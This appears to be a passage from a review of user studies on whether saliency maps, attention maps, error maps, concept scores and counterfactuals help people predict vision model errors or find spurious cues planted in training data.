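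In *HoT* (2025), people verified a language model's answers to arithmetic and reading questions in nearly 25% less time when the response highlighted the facts it had used. This is useful if they checked just as carefully, but they may have been faster because they checked less.

He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, studied answers about images that participants could not see, as is the case for blind users of these models. In one example, a model wrongly answered that a photograph was taken at noon, and mentioned a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. Someone who can't see the photograph can't check those details.

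The researchers therefore gave people two scores for each explanation. For the first, another model turned the explanation's claims into yes/no questions and checked them against the image. The score was the share that it confirmed, which was 0.50 for the noon example. The second measured how well the explanation ruled out other answers:

$$S = \frac{P(\text{explanation supports the model's answer})}{\sum_k P(\text{explanation supports answer } k)}$$

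The noon explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but also supported the correct answer, "afternoon", with a probability of 0.72. The other options were near zero, so the score was 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which suggests that the answer may be wrong.

Each condition had 30 participants for each collection of questions, and the control group saw the explanation without a score. On one collection, seeing the combined score made participants 11.1 points more accurate at predicting whether the model was right. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected correct answers 5.3 points less often. These figures exclude "unsure" responses. A random score did not produce the same improvement.

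This is better than a general increase in doubt, which would have made people reject more correct answers. The scores probably helped because they gave people new information from a second model that had inspected the image. People did about as well when the researchers labeled the score "AI confidence" as when they named what it measured, which suggests that people used it as a warning rather than as a way to understand the model. The experiment had no group that saw the answer without an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanation itself helped or misled people.

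### Highlighted regions in newer systems

In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions*, Indrehus, Duric and colleagues (2026) tested a method closer to a saliency map. Their model answers questions about scanned documents. It first produces a heatmap of the areas relevant to the question, then draws a box around the predicted location of the answer. It crops the page to that box and uses only the crop to produce the answer, so people know where the answer came from, which an ordinary attention map can't guarantee. The restriction reduced accuracy on one large collection of documents, where the model answered 61% of questions exactly right, compared with 80% for a similar model that used the whole page.

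Seventeen people, most of them students, judged six of the model's answers while looking at the document, the heatmap and the box. They accepted 88% of the correct answers and 9% of the wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people with heatmaps accepted more than half of the wrong classifications.

But only two of the six answers were wrong, so the 9% represents about 3 of 34 judgements. The study also had no group without explanations. If a question asks for the name of a university and the name is printed on the page, people can find it and compare it with the model's answer without help. The box may have saved them time or made no difference.

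The box seems well suited to revealing errors. Across nearly 5,000 questions, it covered 70% of the area containing the correct answer when the model was right, but only 13% when it was wrong. If the model takes a date from the wrong line of an invoice, people can see the mistake from the box's position, whereas a classifier's saliency map can highlight the right dog even when the classifier names the wrong breed. Participants found the box more useful than the heatmap, which they rated only 3.7 out of 7 for matching where they would look.

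In a second task, the same people saw six other documents without the model's answers and tried to answer the questions using the box and heatmap. They found the correct answer 88% of the time when the model had been right, but only 15% of the time when it had been wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanations don't create false confidence, and participants were indeed much less sure of their answers when the model had been wrong. The result also suggests that a highlighted region helps little when it is in the wrong place. Participants could still see the rest of the page but seldom found the answer there, although the instructions to rely on the explanation may have discouraged them from looking.

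A highlighted region can also make a wrong answer more convincing, at least to other AI models. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 vision-language models judge answers to questions about images. The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of correct ones when no explanation was given, but only 29.7% and 12.6% when a plausible written justification accompanied the answer. The justifications made the models more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the increase in accepted wrong answers.

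In a further test with 12 of the models, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named. The models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when given no explanation, 57.5% when given a written justification, and 50.3% when given both the justification and the box. Nobody has yet repeated this test with people, who may respond differently. Unlike the box in the document model, this one always surrounded the object named in the answer, even when the answer was wrong, so its position didn't help to identify errors.

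## Better and worse maps in visual question answering

Some attention maps may help people while others mislead them, and an average over all maps can hide this. Three studies from 2019 to 2021 examined whether the quality or kind of map matters in VQA. In all three, people did better with some maps than with others, but none shows that making an ordinary attention map look better helps people predict errors.

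### A guessing game

*Can You Explain That?* (Ray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turns VQA into a game like Twenty Questions. The player sees several similar photographs, one of which the computer has secretly picked. The player types a question, such as "How many people?", and a VQA model answers it for the secret photograph. The player can then ask another question or guess. The player starts each game with ten points, loses one for each question, and scores nothing for a wrong guess. Because the model makes mistakes, the player has to decide which answers to believe. If it answers "5" and only one photograph shows five people, the secret photograph may still be another one in which the model miscounted the people.

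In the first version, about 60 people in six teams chose among 20 photographs and could spend two extra points per question to see explanations. They won 47% of the 157 games in which they requested at least one explanation and 28% of the other 49. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because the players decided when to request them. A team that asked more questions had more chances to request an explanation and also learned more from the answers.

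The second version was better controlled. In it, 69 online workers played 1,469 games, each with five photographs. One group saw attention maps, another saw the model's answers to five related questions, and a third saw both. These three groups alternated between blocks of five games with and without explanations, while a fourth group never saw explanations. The explanations covered all five photographs, so players could check which photograph's explanation best fitted the answer.

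| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention maps | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Related questions and answers | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% |

Attention maps alone made no significant difference. The related answers helped more, probably because they showed players directly how the model interpreted each photograph. In one game, they showed that the model also identified a toilet in a second photograph, so the player asked about a sink before guessing.

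After each answer, players rated the explanation on a five-step scale from "Completely Confusing" to "Helping a lot". When they gave the top rating, they won significantly more often than in their first five games, which had no explanations. When they gave lower ratings, they won about as often as in those games or slightly less often. This overall result combines maps with related answers, and for maps alone even the top rating was associated with only a slight improvement. Müller nonetheless cites the overall result as evidence that highly rated saliency maps help and poorly rated ones do harm.

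Three other workers independently judged whether each explanation was correct for the secret photograph. Players did much worse in games with incorrect maps, but they did no better with correct maps than in games without explanations.

### Whether the ratings show cause

Players rated the explanations before learning whether they had won, so the result could not influence their ratings. But they already had some idea of how the game was going. A player who has just ruled out four of the five photographs has reason to call the explanation helpful, even if only the answer helped eliminate those photographs.

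The researchers checked one alternative explanation, that the games with top ratings were easier. The photographs were about equally hard to tell apart in games with the highest and lowest ratings. A more serious problem is that good maps tended to accompany good answers, which help players win with or without a map. The correlation between the correctness of the map and of the answer was 0.33.

This alone could produce the whole pattern. Suppose maps have no effect, the model answers well in half of the games, and players win 80% of the games with good answers and 50% of the games with bad ones. Suppose also that they call the map excellent in 70% of games with good answers and 30% of games with bad ones. They would then win 71% of the games with excellent maps and 59% of the others. Excellent maps would seem to help and poor maps would seem to hurt, even though players would win 65% of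 all games with or without maps.

The independent ratings have the same weakness, since those workers also judged maps that came with better or worse answers. To establish cause, researchers would have to keep the answer the same and randomly assign people to see a good or a poor map. Müller describes an experiment on estimating ages in which deliberately distorted maps did not change people's accuracy.

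### Adding a map of likely errors

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues investigated why attention maps do so little to help people predict whether a VQA model will be right (*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, 2021). People more often expected a right answer when the map highlighted regions relevant to the question. The researchers measured relevance as the rank correlation between the map and a record of where people had looked to answer the same question.

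The average relevance of the model's attention maps was almost the same for right answers (0.32) as for wrong ones (0.31), so this habit is little help. For example, when asked "What kind of truck is this?" about a picture of a dump truck, the model answered "pickup", even though its attention map highlighted the truck.

The researchers therefore added an error map, which highlights regions that suggest the answer will be wrong. They trained a second network, on questions with known answers, to predict the VQA model's mistakes. This network receives the image features, the question, and the VQA model's attention weights and scores for the possible answers. They produced the map by applying Grad-CAM to this network's prediction of failure.

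Both maps highlight the truck. The attention map marks it as the region the VQA model used, and the error map marks it as a likely source of error, so a person who sees both should expect a wrong answer. The error maps' average relevance was 0.28 when the model's answer was wrong and 0.21 when it was right.

Four groups of online workers saw an image and a question and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Two groups saw error maps along with two new kinds of attention map. One kind used the one of the model's 48 sets of attention weights that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The other came from a network trained to imitate where people look.

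| What people saw | Correct predictions overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.9% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| Best-separating attention map and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 55.1% |

Ray and colleagues report a 30% improvement in their abstract, but the averages rose by only about three percentage points. Most of the gain came from recognising wrong answers. With the best-separating attention map, people became worse at recognising right answers, which suggests that part of the effect came from doubting the model's answers in general. More doubt cannot explain the whole effect, because people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones ($d'$) also rose, from 0.34 without maps to about 0.51 in both groups with error maps.

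It is unclear how much the error map contributed. No group saw it with the ordinary attention map, and no group saw either new attention map without it. The groups also judged different numbers of questions, from about 450 to 790, so some of the questions must have differed. A slightly easier selection could account for part of a three-point gain, and the researchers report no significance test for that gain.

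The second network predicted the VQA model's success with about 70% accuracy, while people who saw its maps reached only 60%. The two figures may come from different mixtures of questions, but they suggest a simpler aid, telling people what the second network predicts. A heatmap made from that prediction shows where the signs of failure are but not how likely failure is.

The area highlighted by a single error map also provides little information. If about half of the answers were wrong, the published statistics imply that the relevance of these maps varied by roughly 0.4 between questions. The average difference between right and wrong answers was only 0.07. That difference is easy to detect across 3,120 questions, but a person looking at one map can hardly use it.

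### Questions about relations

An ordinary saliency map assigns importance to one region at a time, which is a problem when the answer depends on how objects are related. *Explaining Local, Global, And Higher-Order Interactions In Deep Learning* (Lerman, Venuto and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated driver that stops because a car is passing a yield sign, a decision that neither the car nor the sign explains alone.

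Let $y$ be 1 if the sign is present and $c$ be 1 if the car is present, and compare two possible scores for "stop":

$$F_1 = yc \qquad\qquad F_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(y+c)$$

When both objects are present, both scores are 1, and a gradient-based map highlights the sign and the car equally for either score. But if the car disappears, the first score falls to 0 and the second only to 0.5. The cross derivative $\partial^2F/\partial y\,\partial c$, which measures how changing one object alters the effect of the other, is 1 for the first score and 0 for the second.

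Lerman and colleagues built this idea into a method called Taylor-CAM. If $I_i$ is the importance that Grad-CAM gives to region $i$, and $x_{jm}$ is feature $m$ of region $j$, the strength of their interaction is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{\partial I_i}{\partial x_{jm}}$$

The method squares this value, since a change in either direction matters, and displays the strongest interactions as pairs of boxes.

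The researchers tested it on simple pictures of six coloured shapes. A network answered questions about which shape was closest to or furthest from a named object, and how many shapes matched it. Ten people saw explanations for 15 pictures and tried to work out what the network had been asked.

| Question the network answered | Identified with Grad-CAM | Identified with Taylor-CAM |
|---|---|---|
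| Closest shape | 44% | 76% |
| Furthest shape | 14% | 55% |
| Number of matching shapes | 30% | 48% |

Random guessing among three questions would be right 33% of the time, so Grad-CAM seems to have misled people about the furthest shape. For example, if the question is which shape is furthest from the pink square, the map might highlight two shapes on the opposite side of the picture. These may be close to each other, so a viewer who doesn't realise the pink square is the reference point may think the question is about closeness.

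Ten people are too few for precise figures, and the pictures differed between methods. The task was also unusual, because people normally know the question and want to know whether the answer will be right. The study shows that pairs convey a relation better than separate highlights do, but it doesn't test whether pairs help people predict errors.

Saliency maps might help people judge which features affect accuracy if the network compares the wrong objects. In a toy version of the driving task, Taylor-CAM showed that the network sometimes compared cars with one another instead of with the yield sign. Every object had a different colour and the sign was red, so the network could infer that the sign was present if no car was red. A map that only highlighted the cars would not reveal this comparison.

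### Faithful, plausible and error-revealing maps

These studies judged maps by different standards. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that identifies all and only the regions that substantially influence the model's output. A plausible map highlights what a person would consider relevant. An error-revealing map looks different when the model is wrong, so people can use it to predict mistakes.

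The attention map for the dump truck is plausible and could be entirely faithful, but it doesn't reveal the error, which arose after the model had found the truck. Making maps more plausible doesn't solve this. In the 2021 study, the attention maps that imitated people had the highest relevance of any, at 0.57 for right answers, but it was nearly as high for wrong ones, at 0.54.

A map can also reveal errors without being faithful. Ray and colleagues describe an artificial map that is bright in the centre when the second network predicts a right answer and random when it predicts a wrong one. This map contains no information about where the VQA model attended, yet it separated right from wrong answers far better than any real map they tested. It scored 14.5 on their scale, compared with 4.9 for the error map and 3.9 for the best attention map.

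Newer models can also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model from 2023, concentrated its attention on the relevant object in about 15% of 100 sampled failures. For example, it attended only to a chair and answered that there was no chair. In about 22% of the correct cases, its attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. A person who trusted focused maps and distrusted scattered ones would misjudge both kinds of case.

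*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes similar failures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it counted details in altered pictures, such as the legs of a three-legged animal. The model attended to the right details but often gave a wrong count, apparently because it relied on what it had memorised about such objects. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) finds that several models give wrong answers while attending to the right evidence, and improves their answers by using the attention to highlight that evidence for the model. Attention maps can therefore help improve a model's answers even when they don't show a person whether an answer is right.

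### Highlighting what stands out

People often treat a bright region of a saliency map as something the model has learned to use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption using a translucent watermark and 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They trained convolutional networks under three conditions. In the first, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it never appeared.

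The networks trained with the watermark as a useful clue relied on it. Their area under the curve for telling dogs from cats fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark became equally common on both animals. If saliency maps reflected what a network had learned, they should have highlighted the watermark much more strongly for these networks than for the others.

All five saliency methods tested gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The watermark's presence in the photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while only 2% to 3% was explained by whether the network had learned the watermark as a clue or seen it equally often on both animals.

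The way brightness was encoded also affected the maps. When the researchers reversed the encoding, so that bright pixels had low values instead of high ones, three of the methods mostly gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The formula for Integrated Gradients explains why, because it multiplies the averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from a baseline. If the baseline is zero, a pixel stored as zero receives no importance, however the network uses it.

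However, some of this highlighting may be faithful. The networks that had never seen a watermark did slightly worse on photographs that contained one, so the watermark did affect their output, and the maps could have reflected that. But a person who took a highlighted watermark as proof of a learned shortcut would still be wrong about the networks from two of the three conditions. To find out whether a network had learned the shortcut, they would have to edit the photographs, as in the horse-picture experiment.

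Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or attention maps, the usual kinds in VQA. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of a plant disease classifier, Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after the researchers randomised the weights in the network's last layers. Those maps therefore depended on what the network had learned and did not just trace edges in the picture. But a map that passes this test can still highlight a watermark unrelated to the correct answer.

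### How people rate cleaner maps

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, made gradient maps cleaner by changing how they trained the classifier. They trained one version on ordinary images and a second on images with small alterations designed to cause mistakes. They trained a third the same way as the second, but with a filter that smoothed its internal feature maps. They then asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps from all three on a scale from 1 to 5.

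| | Ordinary training | Altered images | Altered images and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map gives enough information to understand the decision | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Faithfulness, clothing images | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness, small photographs | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Classifier's accuracy, clothing images | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
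| Classifier's accuracy, small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The faithfulness score measures how much the classifier's performance falls when the researchers remove the most highlighted pixels. It rose slightly for the small photographs and hardly changed for the clothing images, while the ratings rose by more than a point out of five. Students who preferred the smoothed maps praised them for having less noise and matching the object better, which are signs of plausibility.

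The students trusted the classifiers with cleaner maps more, even though those classifiers made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. Their trust may have been reasonable in one respect, because those classifiers resisted deliberate attacks much better. But the students could not see that from the maps, and Bhusal and colleagues did not ask them to predict whether any classification was right.

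## Finding a feature that experimenters planted

Alqaraawi and colleagues couldn't check whether the features people named were the ones the network used. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting a feature, such as a caption or a particular background, in the training data. They check that the network has learned to rely on it, so they know which answer is correct.

One of these experiments found a much larger benefit from saliency maps than studies using ordinary prediction tasks have. Others found that people often conclude that the network relies on a highlighted cue even when it does not.

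### Planting a cue and checking it

Experimenters plant a cue by making it appear together with one class. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their training photographs in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. A network trained on these photographs can get every answer right from the background alone.

A network may not use the planted cue, so experimenters have to test whether it does. Adebayo and colleagues gave their network pictures of sky and bamboo without animals, and it told them apart 97% of the time. The network could therefore classify images from the background alone, although it might also have recognised a dog on a different background, such as a beach.

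A stricter test adds the cue to images that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, and pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty. They then calculated what they call a spurious score:

$$\text{score} = P\big(f(x + \text{cue}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

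Here $f(x)$ is the network's label for an image without the cue, and $j$ is the class paired with the cue in training. For example, if the network assigns 1,000 untagged X-rays to older age groups, and pasting in the tag moves 900 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers treated a network as flawed if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and every cue.

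Experimenters can ask people several things about a flawed network. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a design in which people identify the network's wrong reasons for its predictions and say whether they would trust it, while a control group sees only the predictions. In another design, people choose between two networks with similar accuracy, only one of which is flawed.

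### Captions that the network did not need

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained one network on photographs whose captions always named the right class, so it could have relied on the word "cab" instead of the car. They trained another on photographs captioned with random words unrelated to the class, such as "rabbit".

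Fifty online workers each judged one of these two networks. They looked at four photographs with their maps for each class and each of two mapping methods, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They then rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture and the caption had each been to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in wrong answers about as often as in right ones.

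The researchers judged answers by how well each network classified photographs without captions. Both networks still did well on cabs, so the picture must have mattered more than the caption. But people who saw maps of the first network thought the caption had mattered more, and people who saw maps of the second noticed no difference in how much the two mattered.

The test without captions is only approximate, because a network that can use either the picture or the caption would also pass it. The people who thought the caption mattered to the first network may therefore have been partly right. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the second network, because using random words could not have made it more accurate.

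People's answers also depended on the mapping method. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the right conclusion, the other did not, so a developer with both sets of maps would not have known which to trust.

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues shows how easily saliency maps can cause false alarms. They compared maps of tagged photographs of dogs with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

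| Saliency method | Similarity to the ideal map, network that relied on the tag | Similarity to the ideal map, network that ignored the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost equally for both networks. The difference was larger for X-rays of hands, with values of 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the one that ignored it. In a watermark experiment published in 2026, Clark and colleagues found a similar problem with five saliency methods.

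False alarms matter most when flawed networks are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 networks rely on a tag, and the maps highlight the tag for 9 of those 10 and for 45 of the other 90. An engineer who trusts the highlighting would flag 54 networks, of which only 9 rely on the tag.

### Deciding whether to recommend a flawed network

In the 2020 study, 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the network's labels and saliency maps, then rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the network to customers.

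The median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on the background when participants saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps. Both networks had a median rating of 3 with Integrated Gradients. Most participants noticed that the flawed network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected networks with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the labels were wrong. Everyone saw maps, so the experiment did not test how people would rate the networks from the labels alone.

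The 2022 study included a group that saw only labels. To test whether maps work better when people know what to look for, the researchers warned only some of the 200 participants about possible misleading cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before.

| What people saw | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
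|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The figures are median ratings on the same five-point scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the flawed network only when they had both a warning and concept scores, and that the other explanations were ineffective.

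The maps may help slightly more than this suggests. People who saw them gave the flawed network a median rating one point below the sound one, whereas people who saw only labels rated it the same or higher. The warning did not change the median ratings of people with maps, but their ratings of the flawed network differed significantly from those of the labels-only group only when they had received no warning. A median on a five-point scale is also a coarse measure, and a company could still sell a network rated 3.

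Asking people whether they would recommend a network is also a poor way to measure whether they have found its flaw. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in its pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Knowing about the cue matters more when an engineer chooses which maps to look at. A map can highlight a hospital tag only if the X-ray has one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise engineers who suspect a cue to use images that contain it and compute maps for the class associated with it. An engineer who hasn't thought of tags may look only at untagged X-rays and miss the problem. Even when the researchers knew what to look for, the maps did not reliably reveal a network's reliance on a blurred background.

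*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) makes the more optimistic argument that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing a cue that nobody has named in advance, and it proposes a way to score how well they do this. But even when explanations differ measurably between a flawed and a sound network, an engineer may not be able to identify the flaw from them, particularly with only one network to examine.

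### Asking about a named concept

The 2022 study uses concept scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects a model's predictions of a class across many images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced TCAV in the same paper as the caption experiment.

The user first collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers computes for each picture. The direction perpendicular to the boundary between the sets, $v$, then represents "more striped". For each zebra photograph $x$, the method calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score $h$:

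$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$$

where $a(x)$ stands for the layer's activations. The concept score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If 80 of 100 photographs have a positive value, the score is 0.8.

Random pictures also produce a direction and a score, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, and keep only concepts whose scores consistently differ from 0.5. In the caption experiment, concept scores agreed closely with the networks' accuracy on photographs without captions. The 50 workers did not see these scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have understood them better than the maps.

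Unlike a saliency map, a concept score measures how a named property affects a model's predictions for a whole class. But someone has to think of the concept first, so an engineer who tests only stripes, ears and grass won't learn whether the model relies on a hospital tag.

### Learning a rule from highlighted examples

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict a network's output after showing them saliency maps for example images. They recruited 1,150 people, and each of the three experiments below includes about 240 who passed the researchers' checks.

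The first experiment used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used two families of leaves that people cannot distinguish by shape, and the third used kit foxes and red foxes, which ResNet-50 often confuses. Only the first network had a known cue, so the other two experiments tested people's predictions but did not establish which features people should have found.

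In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs shown without maps. They could look back at the examples during the test. One group saw no maps, and another saw a substitute that marked whatever stands out to the eye. The other six groups each saw one kind of saliency map. In the experiments with huskies and foxes, half of the network's answers were wrong, so recognising the animal was not enough to predict the network's label.

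The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds from the published scores.

| Maps on the examples | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Substitute | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient multiplied by the image | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
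| Masking | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM raised participants' accuracy on huskies and wolves by 21 points, almost four times the gain in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, which also showed maps only on the examples. Masking and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. The substitute maps did not help, so the benefit can't have come just from looking at the photographs more carefully.

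Gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients led to significant improvements of 8 to 10 points on leaves. Grad-CAM did less well on leaves than on huskies, perhaps because its blurry patches can indicate snow but not the fine veins and edges that distinguish leaves. No method helped on foxes.

Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness did not explain the pattern. Some of the methods that scored best on it were among the least useful to people. Map complexity did not explain the failure with foxes either, but the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The researchers suggest that a map shows people where to look but not what matters there, such as the length or colour of a fox's ears.

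This fits the difficulty with look-alike categories in Shen and Huang's experiments. But the evidence comes from three sets of photographs that differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of similarity. The network may also have had no rule for foxes that anyone could learn from 15 examples, even with a better explanation.

### Why a background is easy to find

The network in the husky experiment was unusually easy to understand because its output depended mostly on one cue. People who worked out that snow meant "wolf" could predict most of its answers without judging how several cues, such as a horse's legs, back and saddle, combine to affect the output.

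Snow also lies beside the animal, so a map can highlight one without the other. People can recognise snow in a new photograph and know that it isn't part of a wolf, so the map only has to draw their attention to it. In Im and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the flawed network had learned to detect the wrong vehicles, and maps did not significantly help people choose between the networks.

Many real flaws lack these advantages. A network may respond to blur, lighting or skin tone, or to several weak cues that matter only in combination. Sixt and colleagues point out that earlier tests of whether people can discover biases mostly used saliency maps and a single, simple bias, such as a background or a watermark.

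### Several features in the same place

Sixt and colleagues built a harder test from computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Peeky's legs were closer to the middle of its body than Stretchy's. When the leg position was ambiguous, colour helped to tell the animals apart, because Peekies were more often blue and Stretchies more often red. Block shape was also related to the type of animal, but the background and the animal's posture were not.

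The researchers could change one attribute of a picture and leave everything else the same. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background. Block shape and background had similar rates, so the researchers also checked whether each change shifted the network's score in a consistent direction. Block shape explained 31% of the variation in the score and background less than 1%. The network therefore relied on legs, colour and shape.

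The researchers then asked people whether each attribute was relevant to the network. Of the 240 people in the main experiment, 192 remained after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers.

One group saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how certain the network was that each showed a Peeky or a Stretchy. A second saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a picture that show what would change the network's answer. A third saw example pictures with highlighted regions, which marked concepts that a program had found in the network's activations.

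| Attribute | Did the network rely on it? | Correct with grid | Correct with counterfactuals | Correct with highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All attributes | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

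Guessing would have given 50%, so the highlighted concepts misled people. About 81% of the people who saw them thought the background mattered, and more than half thought the legs did not. One participant had expected the highlighting to mark only the legs and spine if those were relevant, but said it always covered at least the entire animal.

The researchers did not show the third group ordinary saliency maps because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting cannot separate them. Their result supports that reasoning, but they did not measure how badly people would do with Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

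Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid overall, though they helped people discover the role of colour. They also altered the background very slightly, and some people took this as evidence that the background mattered. The grid needs no explanation method, which makes it a demanding standard for any saliency map. It worked least well for colour. Many people across the groups reasoned that colour could not matter because both animals came in red and blue, and most of them missed that colour made one answer more likely without determining it.

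### Developers looking for faults

In practice, developers don't know how many faults a network has or where to look for them. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) watched 18 machine-learning practitioners inspect a classifier for ten bird species in one-hour sessions.

The researchers had planted several faults. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training photographs did. The network had also learned to recognise hooded mergansers by water, and pine grosbeaks by the red colour of the males, although the females are yellow.

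The practitioners could look at SmoothGrad maps and at the names online workers had given to the highlighted features, such as "cactus" or "green wing". They could also see how often the network used each named feature across the collection and how often its answer was correct when it did. These counts showed whether the network commonly used a feature such as the cactus, which a person looking at a single map would have to guess.

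On average, participants found 3.5 faults, and the most successful found seven. The researchers gave a full point for a fault if the participant also suggested a suitable remedy, and half a point if not. After participants had explored freely, the researchers discussed four specific failures with them, which probably raised the total. No group worked without explanations, so we can't tell how many faults participants would have found from the photographs and labels alone.

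Participants used counts of named features to find frequent problems, such as the cactus, but individual maps were better for finding rare ones. For example, participants worked out that the network had mistaken one American goldfinch for a pine grosbeak because the brightness of the photograph made part of the bird look red.

Some participants wrongly assumed that features highlighted in correctly classified photographs were relevant and that those highlighted in misclassified photographs were irrelevant. A network can classify a photograph correctly for a bad reason, such as recognising a woodpecker by the cactus, and can make an error while using a sensible feature. When the researchers warned them about this assumption, participants thought further about what might be wrong.

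Participants also tended to examine only the species that the network often got wrong. They usually missed faults that had not yet caused errors, such as the reliance on water, unless they found them by accident or the researchers prompted them. Another participant saw a few maps that highlighted colour, concluded that the network had a general colour bias, and looked only for more evidence of it.

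### Naming what the maps highlight

*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports similar problems from interviews with five engineers who use saliency maps at work. One said he normally checked maps only for misclassified images, because producing and arranging them took too long. Another had a classifier with more than 4,000 classes and could examine only a few of them. Others said they could not tell whether an odd map was part of a pattern or noise, and one compared choosing examples to "cherry picking".

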